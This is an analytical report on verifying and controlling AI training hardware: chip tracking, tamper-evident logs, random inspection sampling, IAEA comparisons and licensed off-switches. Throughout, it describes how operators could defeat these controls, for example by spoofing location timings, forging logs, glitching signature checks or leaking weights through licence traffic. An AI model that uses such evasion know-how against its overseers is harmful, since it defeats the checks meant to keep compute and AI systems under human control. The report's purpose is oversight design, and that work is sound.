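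The plan is a working draft that Cankaya published partly to attract corrections, and he or she describes its analysis of possible attacks as under-developed. Cankaya prefers mutual watching to a shared trusted chip, and experience in nuclear arms control supports that preference. Researchers there spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

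### What NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence reports

The monitoring system closest to wide use is NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, a commercial product. NVIDIA (2026) describes it as a program that runs on each server and streams readings to an NVIDIA cloud service. It reports power use, temperature, hardware errors, GPU utilization, and the installed drivers and firmware. It also helps establish where the GPUs are. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the program supports three generations of chips and, on the newer two, uses attestation to confirm that the hardware is genuine and its configuration intact.

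The tool was voluntary when NVIDIA introduced it in December 2025. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, pointed out that this made it a poor defence against smuggling, since operators could decline to use it. NVIDIA later required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to use it if they wanted official partner status, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

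On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA said it would require some AI cloud companies outside the United States to use the tool, so that the US Commerce Department can audit which chips they have and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, which is only about as many as one very large training cluster contains. NVIDIA also plans to visit customers' sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that NVIDIA has not disclosed enforcement procedures or penalties, and TecnoAndroid found no start date for the requirement.

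None of this is a record of training, because the readings don't identify the model, the data or the number of training steps, and a GPU can be just as busy with other work. The program also runs on the host computer, which the operator controls, so a dishonest operator might be able to falsify every reading except the signed attestation. Even a correct location doesn't show who is using a chip, because a company can rent chips in another country without importing any.

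### Can chipmakers track their chips?

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains how to check a chip's location by timing. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs a reply with its secret key. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 km of the server. The operator can delay a reply, which makes the location less certain, but can't make a signal travel faster than light.

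But internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route, so a verifier who allows for the usual detours could mistake a distant chip on a direct private line for a nearby one. Someone who took over the server could also fake the timings, and the method can't find chips in transit or in a warehouse. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They also report that a rudimentary version has worked on H100s.

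In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which NVIDIA is a member, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its location requirements new, untested and potentially infeasible. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* that NVIDIA had said otherwise in private. According to his account in Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), the company's representatives said in technical discussions that of course they could track chips, but never put this in writing. NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

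In other accounts, NVIDIA told Congress the opposite. Former congressional staff told the news site Semafor that in 2025 the company had said tracking would require entirely new technology and would be easy to spoof, according to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026). These accounts are recollections of private conversations, and Foster has a bill to promote, so they are weak evidence about the technology.

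Working systems are better evidence. Besides the H100 prototype and NVIDIA's own product, there is Alphabet's system, which tracks its in-house AI chips across all its data centres, according to two sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Infobae reports that the bill would also accept site inspections or sworn statements in place of location signals, so it is hard to argue that companies could not comply. The concern about spoofing is more serious, because a smuggler would have a strong reason to deceive NVIDIA's tracking system, whereas Alphabet has no reason to deceive its own.

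## Protecting records against tampering and inspecting chips by sample

An operator may keep a chip for years in a building that it guards itself. To rely on a hash logged there, a verifier needs to know that this particular chip produced it, that the logging firmware was running at the time, and that nobody has changed or removed log entries since. Cryptography inside the chip provides some of this assurance, and people who examine a sample of the chips have to provide the rest.

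### How a chip's log becomes believable

Each chip needs a private key that never leaves it. O'Gara and colleagues recommend that the chip generate this key itself, because a factory that generated keys elsewhere and loaded them onto chips could keep copies. A registry lists the matching public key next to the owner's name, so a verifier can tell which chip signed a message.

Signed firmware keeps the chip's owner from avoiding snapshots by loading its own version, provided the chipmaker signs only versions that take them. To rule out older signed versions that log nothing, the chip stores the number of the oldest version it may run in a monotonic counter, which can go up but never down and holds its value when the power is off. Once an update raises the number, the chip won't run older versions.

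An owner could still put off the update until just before an inspection. Shavit therefore suggests that chips attest remotely, well before the inspection, that they have installed the update. An attestation covers only the moment of signing, so the verifier needs the log for the time in between.

The log has to show when an entry is missing. One way is to number the entries with another monotonic counter and store each entry's hash in the next entry. Deleting entry 43 would then leave a jump from 42 to 44, and altering it would mean it no longer matched the hash stored in 44. At one snapshot every ten days, the counter would rise only 36 or 37 times a year. O'Gara and colleagues suggest recording slow counts like this by burning a tiny fuse for each step. A count of arithmetic operations rises far too fast for fuses, and constant writing would wear out flash memory, so the chip might save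 that count once an hour and again whenever the power fails.

Numbering cannot reveal a snapshot that the chip never took. Because snapshots are taken at random times, a chip that runs continuously and logs correctly still has a 5% chance of going 30 days without one, so a single empty month is weak evidence of a problem. But if 200 out of 1,000 chips had an empty month, the verifier would have good reason to investigate, since it would expect only about 50. A signed entry every day, with or without a snapshot, would also help the verifier distinguish chips that were switched off from chips that had stopped logging.

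Anyone who copied the private key could forge the whole log, because the false entries would carry valid signatures. A genuine signature does not guarantee that the contents are true either, since a secure module will sign both corrupted and correct input. Ansari adds that some cryptographic methods are built into a chip's circuits, so the owner would have to replace the hardware if one became obsolete. Shavit notes that hardware-security researchers generally accept that an owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its attestation.

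### Why designers settle for tamper-evident hardware

O'Gara and colleagues define several levels of protection. Tamper-proof hardware would withstand every attacker the verifier has to worry about. Tamper-resistant hardware makes an attack too expensive for some of them. Hardware may also respond to tampering, for example by deleting its keys.

Nobody has yet shown that a tamper-proof AI chip is practical. Much of the research on physical protection concerns smart cards and small controllers, whereas AI chips draw hundreds of watts. A sealed enclosure would have to let the resulting heat out without letting an attacker in, and it would keep technicians from repairing the parts inside. An enclosure that deleted keys whenever it detected an intrusion would sometimes delete them by mistake. Even if each chip averaged one false alarm per century, a cluster of 100,000 would have almost three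 a day.

Tamper-evident hardware only has to preserve a trace of an attack until an inspector arrives, perhaps months later. Shavit argues that most physical attacks damage a chip in ways that would be nearly impossible to hide, especially if it has tamper-evident packaging. One possible design derives the chip's key from measurements of tiny manufacturing irregularities in its enclosure. Opening the enclosure changes those measurements, so the chip can no longer reconstruct the key. This works even if the power is off during the attack, so the enclosure does not need a battery.

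It is less certain that inspectors would recognise the traces of tampering on a modern AI chip. O'Gara and colleagues point out that the growing complexity of chips makes them harder to attack but also makes hidden changes harder to find, and that engineers have not tested existing protections extensively on such chips. Ansari rates physical inspection as usable now, but also cites an auditing framework whose highest level includes short-notice visits and destructive testing of sample chips. The framework's designers do not consider that level feasible yet. Inspectors can probably count the chips in a building today, but it is much harder to show that a state's laboratory has not tampered with a particular chip.

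### What an inspector checks

In Shavit's scheme, the verifier picks chips at random from the operator's stock and does the following with each one:

1. It checks that the serial number matches the one it asked for. This also shows that the operator has not secretly sold the chip.
2. It reads the hashes in the chip's log, to compare them later with the operator's training transcripts.
3. It looks for physical interference with the parts that enforce logging, such as the mechanism that checks firmware signatures.

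A printed serial number is weak evidence that the original chip is present. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's description of the indictment, the scheme allegedly used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for equipment that had already left for China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the credentials of everyone present, examining labels for tampering and confirming that the equipment works. For stronger proof, the inspector can switch on a chip and have it sign a challenge with its private key, which a replica cannot do.

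The inspector can visit the data centre, or the operator can send the chip to a neutral site. Shavit expects security-conscious operators to prefer sending it, because they can remove the storage first and keep foreign inspectors out of the building. Avellar and Grunewald propose a similar scheme for US export controls, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces them, would pick chips at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship each one to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. The short deadline makes it hard to bring a chip back from another country first. It would also leave less time to repair or disguise a chip, which matters more for checking training logs than for enforcing export controls.

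Sending chips away for inspection should not disrupt a data centre much, because operators already replace faulty ones. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at a US supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year because of faults. At that rate, an operator with one million chips would replace about 4,500 a year.

Video is cheaper, but it is better suited to confirming where chips are than to finding tampering, because a camera cannot show whether someone has altered the inside of a chip. An auditor can direct a staff member through the halls on live video and ask for unplanned actions, such as opening a certain rack or holding up a code, which makes it harder to pass off a pre-recorded or AI-generated feed as real.

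### How many chips the verifier has to inspect

The verifier does not have to inspect every chip, because a large training run uses thousands of them and one incriminating snapshot is enough. Shavit's formula gives the number to inspect in each monitoring period:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H/(aTC)) × (1 − e<sup>−f·Tm</sup>))] × Tm/T

The symbols mean:

- **s**: the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period
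- **p**: the chance of detection that the verifier wants
- **H**: the threshold above which the rule applies, in arithmetic operations
- **a**: the number of operations one chip can do in a day
- **T**: the number of days the operator takes to do H operations
- **C**: the number of chips the operator owns
- **f**: the average number of snapshots each chip takes per day
- **Tm**: the length of a monitoring period in days
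- **e**: the mathematical constant, about 2.718

One chip does aT operations in T days, so the run needs at least H/(aT) chips. Dividing by C gives the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part. Snapshots come at random at a steady average rate f, so the chance that a chip takes none in Tm days is e<sup>−f·Tm</sup>, and the chance that it takes at least one is 1 − e<sup>−f·Tm</sup>. Multiplying the chance that the chip took part by the chance that it took at least one snapshot gives the formula for q, the probability that one inspection finds a snapshot from the run.

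All s inspections in one period miss the run with probability (1 − q)<sup>s</sup>. The run lasts T/Tm periods, so the verifier misses it in every period with probability (1 − q)<sup>sT/Tm</sup>. Requiring this to be at most 1 − p and solving for s gives the formula.

In this example, the threshold is 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and the operator has one million chips, each doing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, or 8.64 × 10<sup>19</sup> a day. The run takes 365 days, the monitoring period is 30 days, each chip takes 0.1 snapshots a day and the verifier wants a 90% chance of detection. The run needs about 15,900 chips, or 1.59% of the total, and each chip has a 95% chance of taking a snapshot within 30 days. Multiplying these percentages gives a q of 1.51%. With that value, the formula gives about 12.5 inspections per period, or 152 a year.

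The table shows how the answer changes when one of these figures changes.

| Change to the worked case | Inspections a year |
|---|---|
| None | 152 |
| 0.01 snapshots a day instead of 0.1 | 559 |
| 99% chance of detection | 303 |
| Chips twice as fast | 305 |
| Ten million chips | 1,527 |
| Threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations | 7,641 |

Taking snapshots less often increases the number of inspections needed, but the minimum size of training run to be caught affects it even more. Shavit calculates that catching a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, would take about 24,300 inspections a year at an operator with only 100,000 chips. Sampling therefore works well for policing the largest runs but poorly for small ones.

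The verifier in the worked case has a 90% chance of finding the run over the whole year but only a 17% chance in any one month, so this method is unsuited to stopping a run early.

The figure of 559 is also higher than necessary for a long run. Hashes stay on the chip, so a chip that has trained for ten months is much more likely to hold at least one than a chip that has trained for one month. The formula counts only a single period's snapshots. If it included those from earlier periods, about 190 inspections a year would be enough to catch the year-long run at the lower snapshot rate. But an operator with a million chips could do the same training in a month on 193,000 of them, and catching that would still take inspections at a rate of about 550 a year.

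Shavit also asks whether an operator could avoid detection by changing the number of chips and the length of the run. If the operator uses fewer chips for longer, each chip faces more rounds of inspection, and the chance of detection falls by less than 5% even when the run takes 100 times as long. Using more chips for less time spreads the same number of snapshots over more chips, which makes detection more likely.

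### Where the formula's assumptions may fail

Snapshots taken before a run reaches the threshold do not prove a violation, so the formula covers only runs that continue for at least H more operations after reaching it. In the worked case, the verifier has its 90% chance of detecting a run only once the run reaches 10<sup>27</sup> operations, twice the limit. To have the same chance at the limit, the verifier would have to set H at half the limit, which would double the number of inspections to about 305. Shavit thinks smaller violations may matter little, because models improve slowly with extra computing power.

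The formula also assumes that inspectors always recognise an altered chip. If the operator had disabled logging on every chip in the run and inspectors noticed this only half the time, they would need about 290 inspections a year instead of 152. If they never noticed, more inspections would not help.

The verifier has to choose individual chips at random, although inspecting many chips at a few sites would be cheaper. If the million chips were spread evenly over 100 data centres and the forbidden run filled two of them, a verifier that visited ten random sites a year would have only a 19% chance of visiting at least one of the two that year, however many chips it inspected at each site. Choosing 152 chips at random would involve nearly 80 of the sites, which is a good reason to have the chips sent in for inspection. The operator must not be able to predict the choice or declare certain halls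 off limits, because it could then put the run on chips that won't be inspected.

Several owners might also share a run. Suppose ten operators, each with a million chips, supplied a tenth of the run's chips apiece. A verifier that audited just one of them with 152 inspections would have about a 20% chance of finding any evidence of the run. Shavit proposes treating all the owners as one and sampling from the world's whole stock. Shared runs matter most between states, because a government could order several of its companies to take part.

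Sampling depends on the register of chips, since the verifier cannot sample a chip it doesn't know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.12 million were in China. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller known companies or unknown owners, and the paper concludes that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. The run in the worked case needs about 15,900 chips, less than 0.1% of the world total. An operator that kept that many off the register could do the whole run with no risk of being caught by sampling.

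A register of new chips would be easier to keep complete. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips advanced enough for efficient training. Shavit proposes monitoring their production lines and recording each handover until the chip reaches its final owner, whose name goes into a shared directory. If chips disappeared on the way, the last recorded holder would be responsible. Owners would have to report every sale and every broken chip, and anyone who claimed to have lost a large number would be investigated.

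According to Avellar and Grunewald, US export filings show how many chips a company has shipped to a customer over time, but not how many are at a site now. Only data centres in one special export programme have to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. A chip register that also covered resales abroad would need foreign governments and companies to cooperate, and some may refuse.

Finding chips that are already missing from the register is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten say satellites can reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The 15,900 chips would probably be visible in one building, but might not be if they were split between two, with about 8,000 in each. As the computing power needed for a dangerous model falls, they expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the monitoring of known ones does.

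Sampling also gives no protection against a dishonest chipmaker. If the company that writes the firmware agrees with the operator to hide a way of turning off the log, every chip the inspector sees will have a genuine key, valid signatures and an undamaged case. The problem would be most serious with a state that makes its own AI chips. Shavit suggests building the security parts of chips from public designs, so that rivals can look for hidden functions. Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and AMD have agreed to use one such design, Caliptra. Publishing a design helps, but the verifier still has to check whether the factory followed it.

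### How nuclear inspection compares

The usual model for chip inspections is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Shavit estimates the staff needed to catch any training run of about 10<sup>25</sup> operations, anywhere in the world, within 30 days of its end. If the world has ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, this requires about 232,000 chip inspections a year. At 1,000 inspections each, that is 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. With today's 20.2 million chips, the same calculation gives about 470 inspectors. For the much higher threshold in the worked case, about 3,100 inspections a year would cover the world's stock, assuming chips as fast as the H100.

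Shavit's assumption that one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year is untested. Nuclear Engineering International reports that IAEA inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field on just over 3,000 verification visits in 2023, or about 50 days for each of the 280 inspectors. An inspector with 50 days a year for chips would have to check 20 a day, including a search for tampering. Shavit's figure is more plausible if operators bring the chips to a central laboratory, where inspectors can work all year without travelling.

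The IAEA also leaves equipment in place to monitor material between visits. In 2025 it maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The same number of seals, one per eight-chip server, would cover about 192,000 chips, less than 1% of the world's stock. Seals might therefore be practical for a few sensitive clusters, but an effort on the IAEA's current scale would not be enough to seal every server.

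The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would go further than sampling. It argues that reasonable assurance would probably take a combination of inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and on-chip mechanisms. As a precedent for on-site inspectors, it mentions US slaughterhouses, which may not operate without government inspectors present. Permanent inspectors could catch someone removing or opening a server, which a yearly sample would find only by luck, but they would need daily access to the operator's most sensitive buildings.

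Short notice is already normal in nuclear inspection. Under a procedure called complementary access, inspectors can enter a location within 24 hours, and sometimes within two. Inspectors used it 183 times in 2018, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. A 24-hour deadline for producing a chip would therefore not be unusually strict, although a government might resist it for chips used by its armed forces.

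According to Avellar and Grunewald, the IAEA failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s partly because it relied mainly on routine checks of sites the state had declared. The agency then began to consider everything it knew about a state's nuclear capabilities when deciding what to check. For AI chips, this would mean comparing the register with factory output, trade data, electricity use and satellite images.

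Inspectors can also lose access entirely. The Associated Press article *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026) reports on a confidential IAEA document, which found that after Iran's nuclear sites were damaged, the agency could not carry out inspections there and had no information on the country's stockpile of enriched uranium. Under Shavit's scheme, refusal counts as a sign of guilt, but after an attack on a data centre, a verifier might not be able to tell whether the operator was refusing, the site was unsafe or the chips had been destroyed.

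## Off-switches built into chips

An operator that turns inspectors away can still use its chips. Off-switch designs would change this by making a chip stop unless an outside party keeps authorising it to run. Engineers call this a dead-man's switch, after the train handle that applies the brakes if the driver lets go.

### Why the chip stops by default

The more obvious design is a remote "off" signal. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton thesis, describes one for GPUs. A trusted monitor outside the system sends a 64-byte authenticated message, and a hardware module then disables the GPU or slows it down. The module has no software interface, so an AI system running on the machine should be unable to bypass it. This could suit an operator that wants to stop its own AI system, but it can be defeated by disconnecting the cable that carries the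 message.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to chips that may be in an unknown place, physically shielded and disconnected from the internet. Cutting the connection doesn't help an operator evade a dead-man's switch, because the chips then run out of authorisation, but lawful users need the connection too.

### How an embedded off-switch works

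Petrie's design spreads thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each AI chip. Each block controls a simple but essential function, such as addition or sending data one way or another. The blocks work independently, and each goes through the same steps:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero and the function it controls does not work.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit number. The chip's owner passes this to the authoriser, which could be a regulator or a group of states.
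3. If the authoriser approves, it uses its private key to sign a licence for that number.
4. The block checks the signature with the matching public key, which the factory has wired permanently into the circuit. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation that the block permits reduces the allowance by one.
6. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts its part of the chip until it receives another licence.

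An owner can't reuse an old licence, because it won't match the block's new random number. An owner also can't stockpile licences, since nobody can sign a number that the block hasn't generated yet. However, an owner could perhaps request several licences in a row and build up a large allowance. To prevent this, the authoriser would have to ration licences, or each block would need an upper limit on its allowance.

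The blocks take up little space. Most of each block is a circuit that checks signatures, which needs about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. They could still complicate the chip's layout, and the chipmaker would have to do much of the design work.

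### What an attacker would have to defeat

In computer security, an attacker usually needs only one weak point. Petrie's design tries to reverse this by requiring an attacker to disable most of the blocks on a chip without damaging the functions they control. The main threat in the paper is a secret project with a billion dollars that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. A sudden change in voltage might make one block skip a check, but such attacks are unreliable, and this one would have to work on thousands of separate circuits. An ion beam can edit circuits individually, but the features on modern AI chips are smaller than most common ion-beam tools can resolve. Disabling over half of the blocks on 10,000 chips would also take more than 50 million edits.

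Many copies of a block do not protect against a flaw in its design. If one block accepts a forged licence, every block of that type will accept one. Petrie therefore suggests putting several types of block on each chip, including some that use different cryptography and some that use none.

A block without cryptography would store 10,000 secret bits that the authoriser also knows. Each licence would have to contain 50 of these bits, which the block picks at random. After five years of roughly monthly licences, someone who had kept every licence might know half of the secret bits. Petrie estimates that forging a licence would then take about a year at one guess a second.

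This looks too optimistic. An attacker could ask for a new set of 50 bits after every wrong guess. Each bit would be either known or a coin toss, so the attacker would get it right three times out of four. They would get all 50 right about once in 1.8 million attempts, which would take about three weeks at one attempt a second. The weakness would matter less if the chip also had other types of block, since the attacker would have to defeat those as well.

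An operator might also avoid the blocks altogether by rewriting its programs to use only the parts of the chip that no block controls. To rule this out, auditors would have to check the chip's physical layout. Ansari sees another weakness, which is that the blocks are exposed across the chip's surface with no single tamper-proof boundary around them. Petrie lists an enclosure as an extra protection.

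All of a chip's blocks might also depend on one small processor to send out their random numbers and bring back the licences. Tampering with this processor would not unlock the chip, because the blocks do not trust it, but a fault in it could stop the chip.

### Why long licences make slow brakes

Suppose a licence allows a chip to run for 12 hours. If the authoriser stops issuing licences just after a renewal, the chip will keep working for another 12 hours. It will also keep working for up to 12 hours if a network failure prevents renewal. The authoriser can't shorten the shutdown delay without also reducing how long a lawful user can keep working during an outage.

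A training run would continue for nearly the full 12 hours, because operators would keep all their chips topped up to avoid stalls during brief network faults. If 100,000 chips instead renewed at random times, each just as its allowance ran out, then one would reach zero every 0.4 seconds once renewals stopped. A fully synchronous run would stall almost at once, because its chips have to wait for one another.

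The table compares different licence periods. The third column assumes that 100,000 H100s each do 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, which is about their theoretical peak in 16-bit arithmetic. The last column assumes 10,000 blocks per chip.

| Licence period | Longest delay before a stop, and longest outage survived | Operations that 100,000 H100s could still do | Signatures a second for one million chips |
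|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 16.7 million |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 3.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 2.8 million |
| 12 hours | 12 hours | 4.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 231,000 |
| 3 days | 3 days | 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 39,000 |
| 7 days | 7 days | 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 17,000 |

Petrie recommends licences that last long enough, for example a few days, to restore communication by other means. In an extreme case, someone could carry the random numbers and licences on storage devices. Licences of this length cannot stop a chip within minutes, but they could prevent a training run that needs months from finishing. They are therefore much better suited to limiting training than to an emergency in which AI agents are already causing damage.

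The authoriser could issue shorter licences when the danger seemed greater, but each chip would first use up its existing allowance. The authoriser could also give short licences to cloud companies with reliable networks and longer ones to remote sites. A chip could perhaps have both kinds of switch. An "off" message would stop it at once, and if the operator blocked the message, the chip would still stop when its licence ran out.

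An allowance also limits a chip's work more strictly than its running time. In Petrie's 2025 design, only operations reduce the allowance, so it would last twice as long on a chip running at half speed. An operator could keep some chips switched on but idle, then use their allowances after the authoriser had cut the operator off.

### Signing licences for a million chips

Every block needs its own licence. One million chips with 10,000 blocks each, renewing twice a day, would need 20 billion licences a day, so the authoriser would have to sign about 231,000 a second. Over five years this comes to roughly 36 × 10<sup>12</sup> licences, the total Petrie gives. Petrie writes 1,000 blocks per chip in this calculation, but the total is correct only for 10,000.

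Ordinary servers could produce signatures this fast, but doing it securely is harder because the private keys should stay inside specialised, protected hardware, which is usually slower. The load would fall to about 23 signatures a second if the authoriser signed once per chip, using a single hash that covered the random numbers from all of that chip's blocks. Each block would then need extra circuitry to check that the hash included its own number.

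A power cut resets every chip's allowance to zero, which causes a sudden peak in demand for signatures. If a site with 100,000 chips lost power even briefly, it would need a billion signatures before all its chips could run again. At 231,000 a second this would take 72 minutes, and longer if the authoriser was also renewing everyone else's licences. Even a three-day licence would not help if a storm cut off both the power and the network.

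The random numbers might also worry an operator that keeps its data centre disconnected to protect its weights, because someone could secretly alter the chips to send out encrypted weights instead. Petrie estimates that a chip would send out about 10 kB per renewal, but this again fits about 1,000 blocks. With 10,000 blocks it would be 160 kB, and a site with 100,000 chips renewing twice a day would send out 32 GB a day. At that rate, a one-terabyte model could leave the site in about a month.

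### Who holds the keys

Anyone who stole the authoriser's private key could license chips without limit. The chipmaker could not replace the matching public key, because it is part of the circuit. If every copy of the private key were lost, the chips would stop permanently. Petrie suggests keeping encrypted backups in several places and using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft or loss would not affect every chip.

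Several parties could also share control, so that a licence is valid only if enough of them sign it. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), published on the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's website, describes a similar scheme in which chips need regular firmware updates that several parties have approved.

The number of signatures required determines how easily the parties could abuse the system. Suppose five governments each hold a key and a licence needs three signatures. Three governments would have to collude to license chips improperly, and three would have to refuse to sign to shut chips down. If a licence needed all five signatures, improper licensing would be much harder, but any one government could shut down every chip. Requiring more signatures makes improper licensing harder but sabotage easier, so states negotiating a treaty would have to decide which they feared more.

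### Firmware licences for existing chips

Embedded blocks can't be added to chips that already exist. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a simpler version that chipmakers could install as a firmware update, possibly within a year. The licence is a small signed file containing a licence number, the identity of one chip and a permitted number of clock cycles. The chip counts its cycles and halts when it reaches the permitted number. The paper's example licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which would last nearly six days at two billion cycles a second.

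The firmware prevents reuse by recording the number of each licence and accepting only higher numbers. This record has to be in memory that the owner cannot rewrite, such as the fuses that an H100 already uses to block old firmware. Petrie thinks a chip might have only tens or hundreds of these fuses to spare. With 100 of them and a five-year life, a chip could use one licence every 18 days, so a stop could take up to 18 days to take effect.

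The chip could instead generate a random number whenever it needed a new licence, much as the embedded blocks do. This would save fuses and prevent owners from stockpiling licences, which they can do with numbered licences by requesting them early and storing them. Petrie's other remedy for stockpiling is to issue new licences only after a chip has attested that it used the old ones. A firmware licence also loses its unused allowance when the chip is switched off.

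Firmware licensing relies on signed firmware. An attacker could disturb the chip's voltage while it checks the signature, and load firmware that ignores licences. One leaked chipmaker key, or one signed release with a serious flaw, could unlock many chips without anyone touching their circuits. Petrie argues that attacks on the hardware would still be expensive and hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) says firmware controls "are not intended to achieve perfect security". They would reduce the number of smuggled chips that work.

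An authoriser could also use licences to enforce a verifier's requests for records. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest renewing a chip's licence only after auditors have received evidence that its past use followed the rules. An operator that refused to provide a snapshot or a training transcript would lose the use of its chips, but disputes over honest errors in the evidence could also stop lawful work.

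### The guarantee processor

The guarantee processor, the sealed-in monitor that Ansari suggests for counting operations, could also control a chip. It comes from a design called the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a processor that could enforce a set of rules on the chip it monitors. The rules could be more detailed than those of a basic security block, which only allows work or stops it. For example, the processor could limit which other chips the AI chip exchanges data with, or stop a run that reached a set number of operations. Such a stop would not have to wait for a licence to expire, but the parties would need to have written the rule in advance.

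According to Petrie and Aarne, an enclosure used to check a chip's past use only has to show signs of tampering, but one used to control future use has to disable the chip permanently before an attacker can remove the controls. They suggest doing this with charged capacitors that would send a damaging surge through the chip, built-in fuses that would make it unusable, or a small amount of reactive material ignited on its surface. A false alarm would therefore destroy an expensive chip.

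When Petrie and Aarne wrote, only four devices on sale had the highest US security rating for cryptographic hardware, and none was an AI chip. They think a state could probably break into the best enclosures available, though they could not estimate the cost per chip.

The guarantee processor would be hardest to remove if it were built into the AI chip. An operator could introduce it faster by replacing the network card that connects each server to the cluster with one that contains the processor. These cards already handle the traffic between servers, and companies other than NVIDIA make them, so this might need less help from the chipmaker. However, the card would be easier to detach. Removing it would disconnect the server from the cluster and stop it from contributing to a large run, but the server's own chips might still be usable.

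Ansari describes the guarantee processor as a single point of failure. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and acting on the majority's answer. But they warn that having several suppliers may increase the risk that one compromised processor is used to sabotage the chip.

| | Firmware licence | Guarantee processor | Embedded blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of introduction | Fastest, and could cover chips already sold | Slower, but a separate device could cover existing servers | Slow, and only for new chips |
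| Security | Depends on the chip's existing protections | Depends mainly on the enclosure | An attacker must defeat thousands of circuits per chip |
| Main single points of failure | The chipmaker's signing key and the start-up check | The processor and its enclosure | A flaw common to all the blocks, and the link that delivers licences |
| What it can enforce | A limit on running time | Detailed rules about the work | A limit on the amount of work |

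All three designs also depend on whoever holds the keys for licences or updates. A regulator that needed to act quickly would probably have to start with firmware. Petrie's proposal allows for this, because the same licences could later work on chips with stronger protection.

### NVIDIA's case against kill switches

In August 2025 NVIDIA published its objections to built-in off-switches in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. According to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025), NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., wrote the post after the Chinese regulator summoned the company over alleged security risks in its chips. NVIDIA therefore had a commercial reason to deny that anyone could switch off its products remotely, but that does not make its arguments wrong.

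In the post, NVIDIA objects to the power that a kill switch would give others. It compares the switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake in case the dealer decides that the owner should not be driving. It also argues that a built-in switch would be a permanent flaw and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Its example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with government access that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip, and users lost confidence in the system. NVIDIA expects kill switches to damage trust in American technology in the same way.

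The main safeguard against abuse is to split the keys among several parties. If the authoriser carefully chose how many signatures to require, no single official, company or hacker could issue or withhold licences. But this works only if the key holders are independent of one another. Five agencies of the same government would offer little protection against that government, and a foreign customer would have little reason to trust them.

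In response to concerns about hacking, Petrie says that the main type of block stores only a public key, so an attacker who took a chip apart would learn nothing that could unlock other chips. The Clipper Chip is an imperfect comparison because it gave the government a way to read private messages, while a stolen licensing key would let a thief run chips but would not reveal anyone's data.

NVIDIA's concern about hostile actors is still partly justified. An attacker could stop chips that use a dead-man's switch without a key, by keeping the authoriser offline for longer than the licences last. Longer licences make this harder but slow down an emergency stop. An authoriser for millions of chips would be an obvious target in a war.

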